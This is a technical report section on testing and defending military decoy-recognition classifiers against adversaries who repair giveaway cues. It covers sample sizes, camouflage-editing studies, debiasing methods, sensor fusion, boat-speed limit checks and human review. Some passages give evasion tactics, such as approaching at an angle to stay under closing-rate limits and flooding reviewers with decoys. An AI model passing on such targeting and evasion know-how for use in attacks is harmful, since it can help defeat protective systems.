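The miss rate is the share of decoys that the classifier accepts as real. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the classifier rejects all of n independent decoys is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate p is below 5 percent, testers need enough decoys that a classifier with a 5 percent miss rate would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. If the classifier rejects every decoy, 59 are enough, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1 percent and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8 percent. If it accepts one, testers need 93 in total. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes 299 decoys, all rejected.

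Testers can use the same 59 decoys for every repair because they compare each decoy with itself. But to make a claim with 95 percent confidence about all 28 single and paired repairs at once, they need 124 decoys, all rejected under every repair, if they divide the 5 percent risk equally among the repairs.

Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer decoys. In the invented table, repairing heat and texture changes the label of about 70 percent of decoys, so a test on three has a 97 percent chance of showing at least one changed label.

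These numbers assume independent decoys. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes an infrared video collection of military vehicles in which successive frames are "almost identical". As in training, a thousand such frames of one decoy count as roughly one example, and testing 59 copies of one decoy model supports a claim only about that model.

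### What a pass proves

A pass shows that the classifier rejected these decoys, with these repairs, through these sensors and in these conditions. The 95 percent figure applies only to decoys drawn from the same mix, not to ones that an enemy has since redesigned. A pass also doesn't show whether the classifier relies on cues that nobody thought to edit, and testing more decoys with the same repairs doesn't help. For example, testing 10,000 dummies with repaired heat signatures would not show whether the classifier relies on the padding around a cropped image.

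## Which defences reduce dependence on one cue, and what do they cost?

Developers can weaken a classifier's dependence on one cue by changing its training pictures, its training objective, its sensors or the cues it measures. They can also let it pass doubtful cases to a person. Most of these defences have drawbacks, usually rejecting more real vehicles, taking more time or needing more equipment. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on a decoy classifier.

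### Varying the training pictures

A cue that looks the same on decoys and real vehicles cannot separate them. Developers can therefore break a shortcut by adding training pictures in which the cue varies within each class. They can paste each object onto many kinds of ground, edit thermal pictures so that some decoys have warm engine decks, or photograph real tanks that have cooled overnight.

The three-cue example, in which heat looked right on 98 percent of real vehicles and 2 percent of decoys, shows the trade-off. Suppose the developer edits the training decoys so that heat looks right on half of them. Right heat then multiplies the odds that an object is real by only 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96, so wrong texture, which divides the odds by 9, outweighs it. If the adversary repairs the heat of every decoy, the retrained classifier still rejects 90 percent of them, while the original rejected none.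 If the adversary repairs texture instead, the retrained classifier rejects 78 percent. The adversary must repair both for it to accept every decoy.

The defence raises the share of real vehicles the classifier rejects from 2 percent to 10.4 percent. The classifier rejects 97.8 percent of unrepaired decoys, about the same as before, so the defence doesn't help the developer until someone repairs the decoys' heat.

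The best measurements come from tests on camouflaged military vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a team from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. They then tested it on 303 real pictures of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its outline largely visible. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the detector names vehicles and draws boxes around them.

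Camouflage cut the score from 86.6 to 56.8. The team then used image-editing models, guided by text descriptions, to add camouflage to the training pictures, and mixed one edited picture with every three originals. As a cruder alternative, they drew black bars across the pictures.

| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
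| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With edits by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With edits by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edits by Qwen after extra training | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

*Mean average precision, averaged over three training runs.*

Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Black bars recovered 5.8 points, so part of the benefit probably came from hiding parts of the vehicle during training. The rest depended on how realistic the edits were. Neither editor drew multi-spectral camouflage convincingly from a description, and their edits lowered the score for it. After the team trained Qwen further on 14 pairs of pictures with and without this camouflage, the score rose slightly above the original,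 but by less than the variation between runs. Raising the share of these edits to half brought the multi-spectral score to 79.8 but cut the overall camouflage score to 64.9.

Dummy vehicles are also a specialised subject, so an editor may draw a generic warm patch where a real engine deck would show a particular heat pattern. Developers would probably need some real examples of each kind of repair to train the editor.

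Edited pictures can also introduce a shortcut. Flux rendered camouflage more sharply than the rest of the picture, and a detector trained only on Flux's edits scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones. The team concluded the detector had learned traces of the editing. If the developer of a decoy classifier edited only the decoys, such traces would perfectly distinguish them from real vehicles. Editing pictures of real vehicles with the same editor at the same rate removes this difference, provided the edits leave similar traces on both.

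The study used one detector, and the team appears to have chosen the one-to-three mix by comparing scores on the camouflaged test pictures, which may slightly inflate the gains. The team also knew which kinds of camouflage to describe. The results therefore support editing as a defence against a change developers expect, but provide little evidence that it works against one they haven't thought of.

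Cropping training images in different ways can leave a shortcut in place. A common method in radar work cuts squares 88 pixels wide from images 128 pixels wide, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 slightly different crops of each image. Every crop still shows the same field, so a network can still learn to identify the vehicle by the field. Pasting the vehicle onto other ground breaks that link, but it can leave a visible outline or the wrong shadow. Imaging both classes at the same sites avoids those problems, but it takes more organisation and the classifier may still fail at new sites.

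### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises average error, so a large group of easy pictures can outweigh a small group of difficult ones. In the bird example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a network can rely on the background and fail on the few landbirds photographed on water. Group-balanced training gives each combination of class and cue equal influence, however many pictures it contains.

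In the three-cue example, 1,000 real vehicles and 1,000 decoys divide into 980 warm real vehicles, 20 cold real vehicles, 20 warm decoys and 980 cold decoys. To give these groups equal influence, each picture in the small groups counts 49 times as much as one in the large groups. Heat then carries no information about the class, so the classifier relies on texture. It gets 90 percent right in every group, including the cold real vehicles and warm decoys that a heat-only classifier always gets wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures falls from 98 to 90 percent.

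A stricter version concentrates on whichever group currently does worst. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average error L for each group in a batch of pictures.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ηL), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups with large errors gain weight.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group errors.

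Both versions require the developer to know the cue and record it for every picture. That is feasible for heat, which software can measure, but not for a cue that nobody has noticed. Twenty warm decoys may also all come from one design, which a large network can memorise. If the training set has no warm decoys, weighting cannot help, so the developer has to edit or build some first.

Last-layer retraining needs far less data and computing than retraining the whole network, because it changes few weights. A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers have extracted into a score. Developers train the whole network normally, freeze everything except that layer, and refit it on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This could shorten the time a new decoy design works. But the last layer can only use features that the earlier layers extract. If the network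 removed most of its training error by using heat before it learned to recognise edges, refitting the last layer may not help much.

Some methods try to reduce reliance on the background without any labels for it. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, treat the ground in a radar image as a confounder, a factor that creates a misleading link between the image and the label. Their training procedure works as follows:

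1. One network converts each radar image into a table of features.
2. Another network processes the same image and produces a weight for every entry in that table.
3. The program multiplies the features by the weights, with the aim of strengthening what comes from the vehicle and weakening what comes from the ground.
4. A shared final layer labels the image from the original features and again from the weighted ones.
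5. The program adds the errors, L = L_original + λ · L_weighted, and updates the final layer and both networks to reduce the total.

Here λ sets how much the weighted features count. Of five values between 0.001 and 1, 0.1 worked best.

On the standard MSTAR test, the method raised the VGG16 network's accuracy from 92.8 to 98.6 percent and ResNet18's from 95.7 to 98.2 percent. The accuracy of a network that already trained on the 1,681 crops per image rose from 98.4 to 99.2 percent. With the radar beam at 30 degrees instead of 15, VGG16's accuracy rose from 96.4 to 98.4 percent. On versions of the T-72 tank that were missing from the training set, it rose from 90.9 to 94.0 percent, though accuracy on one version rose by only half a point.

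These gains do not establish that the networks relied less on the ground. The training error does not identify which features belong to the ground, so the second network can learn to strengthen any feature that helps predict the labels. Shaya's masking controls showed that the ground does help predict them in MSTAR. Dong and colleagues could have answered the question by hiding the vehicle or replacing the ground after training, but they did neither. They found that VGG16 and ResNet18 did worse as more ground became visible in both training and test images, which supports their diagnosis of the problem but does not necessarily show that their method fixes it.

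Developers can instead mark the irrelevant pixels and penalise the network for responding to them. The basic method, which its inventors named "right for the right reasons", adds this term to the usual error:

λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

The mask m is 1 for pixels someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the others. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much the network's output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and gradient pixel by pixel. The penalty is therefore large when small changes to irrelevant pixels strongly affect the output.

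A network can have a gradient near zero at a training picture and still respond strongly to a larger change in that picture. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, 2025) therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a chosen range of changes to the marked pixels. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical, so they tried approximating it by random sampling, by a directed search and by calculating a guaranteed upper limit.

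Ghitu and colleagues first tested handwritten digits with a cue planted in each picture. Accuracy in the worst group was 22.4 percent after ordinary training, 85.4 percent with the basic penalty and 94.7 percent with the upper-limit method. On photographs of skin lesions, where a bandage can serve as a shortcut, the basic penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7 to 63.0 percent but cut average accuracy from 82.0 to 72.5 percent. The newer methods avoided that loss. Their average accuracy was 85.4 to 87.3 percent, and their worst-group accuracy was 66.7 to 78.2 percent. The worst-group figures varied by as much as 9 points between runs. Ghitu and colleagues also report that the method works with masks on only 20 percent of the training examples, which saves time because masks are slow to draw.

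A decoy classifier's developer could use an object's outline as the mask to discourage the network from using the ground or the padding around a crop. This would not help with heat or paint, because those cues occupy the same pixels as the vehicle, and a mask specifies which pixels to use but not which of their properties.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

A network that loses its strongest shortcut may rely on another shortcut instead of a genuine cue. Zhiheng Li and co-authors, who created the UrbanCars images, found in 2023 that data often contain several shortcuts and that reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on others. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), which covers language models, also reports this effect and suggests further research on measuring how shortcuts influence each other.

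When a penalty stops the network from using one cue, its error rises on the pictures it classified by that cue, and training reduces that error by using the next easiest cue. A developer who suppresses the ground cue may therefore get a classifier that relies on paint. The developer has to repeat all the cue tests after each defence, because testing only the suppressed cue would show the improvement and miss the new dependence.

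In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to handle several shortcuts without knowing what they were. They added a class-specific watermark to each training picture, so both the watermark and the natural background indicated the class. They then tested the networks on pictures with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both.

The method trains two copies of a network, one after the other. The first copy gets an extra penalty for confident wrong answers, because networks that follow shortcuts tend to be overconfident. The second copy learns from the first one's predicted probabilities as well as the true labels. While it trains, the program hides a random 10 percent of image patches from its attention, the mechanism that decides how much each part of a picture contributes. The program also keeps the second copy's attention to the other patches close to the first copy's, so that it cannot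 concentrate on another shortcut instead.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training set | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Misleading background | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Misleading watermark | 73.6 | 80.4 |
| Both misleading | 74.2 | 78.7 |

*Accuracy in percent on nine classes of photographs.*

The improvement is considerable, since nine existing methods changed each of these misleading-picture scores by less than one point. The network still lost 19 points when both cues misled it. On pairs of questions that the network had to label as duplicates or not, the method raised accuracy from 23 to 55 percent for non-duplicates that shared many words, but lowered it from 85 to 70 percent for true duplicates. A decoy classifier with the same trade-off would catch more repaired decoys but also reject more real vehicles.

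Random hiding also works only for cues that occupy part of the picture. Hull temperature shows across the whole vehicle, so a classifier can still read it easily when a tenth of the patches are hidden.

### Adding sensors

Using several sensors makes deception harder when the adversary must change the decoy separately to fool each one. For example, a warm panel changes a decoy's thermal image but does little to its radar echo. Whether the adversary must fool every sensor depends on how the classifier combines their readings.

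As a hypothetical example, suppose a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar each accept 95 percent of real vehicles and 10 percent of decoys, with independent errors. Redesigning the decoys to fool one sensor makes them all look real to that sensor but doesn't affect the others.

| Rule for accepting an object | Real vehicles rejected | Decoys rejected, no repair | One sensor repaired | Two sensors repaired |
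|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the thermal sensor | 5% | 90% | 0% if thermal | 0% if thermal is one of them |
| Two of three must accept | 0.7% | 97.2% | 81% | 0% |
| All three must accept | 14.3% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Calculated from the invented rates above.*

The strictest rule keeps a 90 percent rejection rate after two repairs, but it rejects one real vehicle in seven. The two-of-three rule makes the fewest errors on real vehicles and still withstands one repair fairly well. Real sensors would perform somewhat worse because their errors are correlated. Rain can both flatten thermal contrast and blur a camera's view, and a metal mock-up can improve both the outline and the radar echo.

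A network that learns its own way of combining all three inputs may follow only one, because the sensor with the easiest cue can keep the network from learning much from the others. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which models with several kinds of input relied heavily on the more informative kinds and neglected the rest. Reifschneider cites work in which an attack on one sensor made a combined system fail even though the other sensors were correct, and concludes that an unaffected sensor helps only if the system explicitly checks for disagreement between sensors.

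Developers can test whether a network depends on one sensor by giving it a decoy's thermal image with a real vehicle's radar image, and then the reverse. If its answer always follows the thermal image, the radar adds equipment but no protection. Blanking one sensor at random during training forces the network to learn something from the others, but doesn't guarantee that their data can outweigh a strong signal from one sensor.

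Reifschneider's proposed port defence has an explicit rule that sounds an alarm when the radar tracks a boat the camera does not detect. A disguised boat passes this check because the camera detects it, so the system also compares the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar. Both checks depend on matching each radar track to the right boat in the picture. Reifschneider assumed this could be done, but it may be difficult in crowded water. Matching a satellite radar image to a drone picture taken hours later would be harder, because a vehicle may have moved.

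### Checking behaviour that the function requires

The boat study is the clearest published example of a defence based on what an object has to do, which for an attack boat is to reach its target. Reifschneider used a week of recorded harmless traffic off the US coast to set limits for each type of boat on speed and closing rate, the speed at which the distance to the protected site shrinks. For pleasure boats, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate.

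The closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 percent of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots, while the speed check flagged only 12 percent, because these boats stayed below the speed limit but well above the closing-rate limit. Most of the speed check's flags had nothing to do with the attack, since the same flags appeared in the recordings of harmless boats that Reifschneider had used to build the simulations.

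The closing-rate check alone gave false alarms for 4.3 percent of harmless approaches, the speed check alone for 2.8 percent, and the two together for 4.9 percent. The combined rate was 12.3 percent for pleasure boats, the most plausible disguise. At a hypothetical port with 200 approaches a day, 4.9 percent would mean about ten false alarms daily. The checks also flagged harmless boats more often when they came close to the site. In 27 percent of the main simulated attacks, the closing-rate check had already raised a flag during the harmless part of the recording.

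An attacker who knows the limits can approach at an angle. A boat travelling at speed v, at an angle θ from the direct line to the site, closes at v · cos θ. At 20 knots and 60 degrees, it closes at about 10 knots, just under the limit. Within 4 nautical miles, the two checks together flagged only 27 percent of such attacks. When the boat kept to this path from 12 nautical miles out, they flagged 1 of 30, but the trip took 70 minutes. At 30 knots and 70 degrees, the boat also closed at about 10 knots, but it exceeded the speed limit and the checks flagged 99 percent of attacks.

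Staying under both limits therefore slows the attacker. A boat starting 6 nautical miles away needs at least 31 minutes if it closes at no more than 10.9 knots, compared with 11 minutes if it heads straight in at 30 knots. An attacker can shorten the last part by turning towards the site one nautical mile out. The checks flagged 92 percent of the 20-knot boats that did this, but the median warning was half a minute.

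The recorded positions stood in for radar, and the main set of 121 simulations came from only 56 trips, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

The nearest equivalent for ground decoys is to check whether an object moves, which takes days instead of minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real launcher moves on 30 percent of days and a dummy on 5 percent. After three days without movement, the odds that the object is a dummy have grown by a factor of 2.5, and after seven days by 8.5. The adversary can defeat this check by moving the dummies more often, which takes crews and vehicles, or by leaving real launchers still, which makes them less useful. The wait is also a risk for the classifier's owner, since a real launcher may fire before the week is over.

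### Declining to decide

A classifier can also return "unsure" and pass the case to a person. If its score is a probability, the operator can set two limits, and the classifier decides only when the score falls outside them.

With limits of 10 and 90 percent, the three-cue classifier would be unsure about objects whose heat contradicts both their texture and their edges. Before any repair, it would refer 3.4 percent of real vehicles and 3.4 percent of decoys for review. If the adversary repaired the heat of every decoy, the classifier would refer 72 percent of them. The other 28 percent would pass as real without review because their texture or edges also look right.

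For an area with 40 real vehicles and 60 decoys, the number of referrals would grow from about 3 to 45. At an assumed two minutes each, reviewing them would take an hour and a half instead of 7 minutes, and a vehicle that moves every half hour may be gone before anyone reviews it. Only one or two of the 45 objects would be real, so an operator who rejected them all unseen would miss about 3.4 percent of the real vehicles. The sudden rise in referrals may be more valuable than the reviews, because it shows the operator that the decoys have changed.

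A classifier can refer suspicious decoys for review only if conflicting cues lower its confidence. A model that learned heat alone stays confident, so it accepts all the repaired decoys and refers none. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks were more overconfident on pictures with misleading cues. Developers can train separate classifiers on heat, texture and shape, and refer any object on which they disagree, but real vehicles with mud, added armour or cold engines then cause more disagreements.

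People also make mistakes when they review images. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera watch in which two-thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event, and experienced staff did no better than novices. The Finnish participants who judged photographs of tanks were slower and less accurate with fakes. Neither experiment measured how long a person takes to check a classifier's doubtful cases, and nobody seems to have published such a measurement for decoys.

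An adversary can also exploit the review by using many decoys with only some of their giveaway cues fixed. These can keep the reviewers busy while the real vehicles move.

The operator must also decide what happens when the time for review runs out. For a strike on a parked vehicle, holding fire is usually the safer default, though it spares some real targets. In air defence, an unidentified drone may reach a city within minutes, so a defender who cannot review it in time will probably have to fire, even though it may be a foam decoy.
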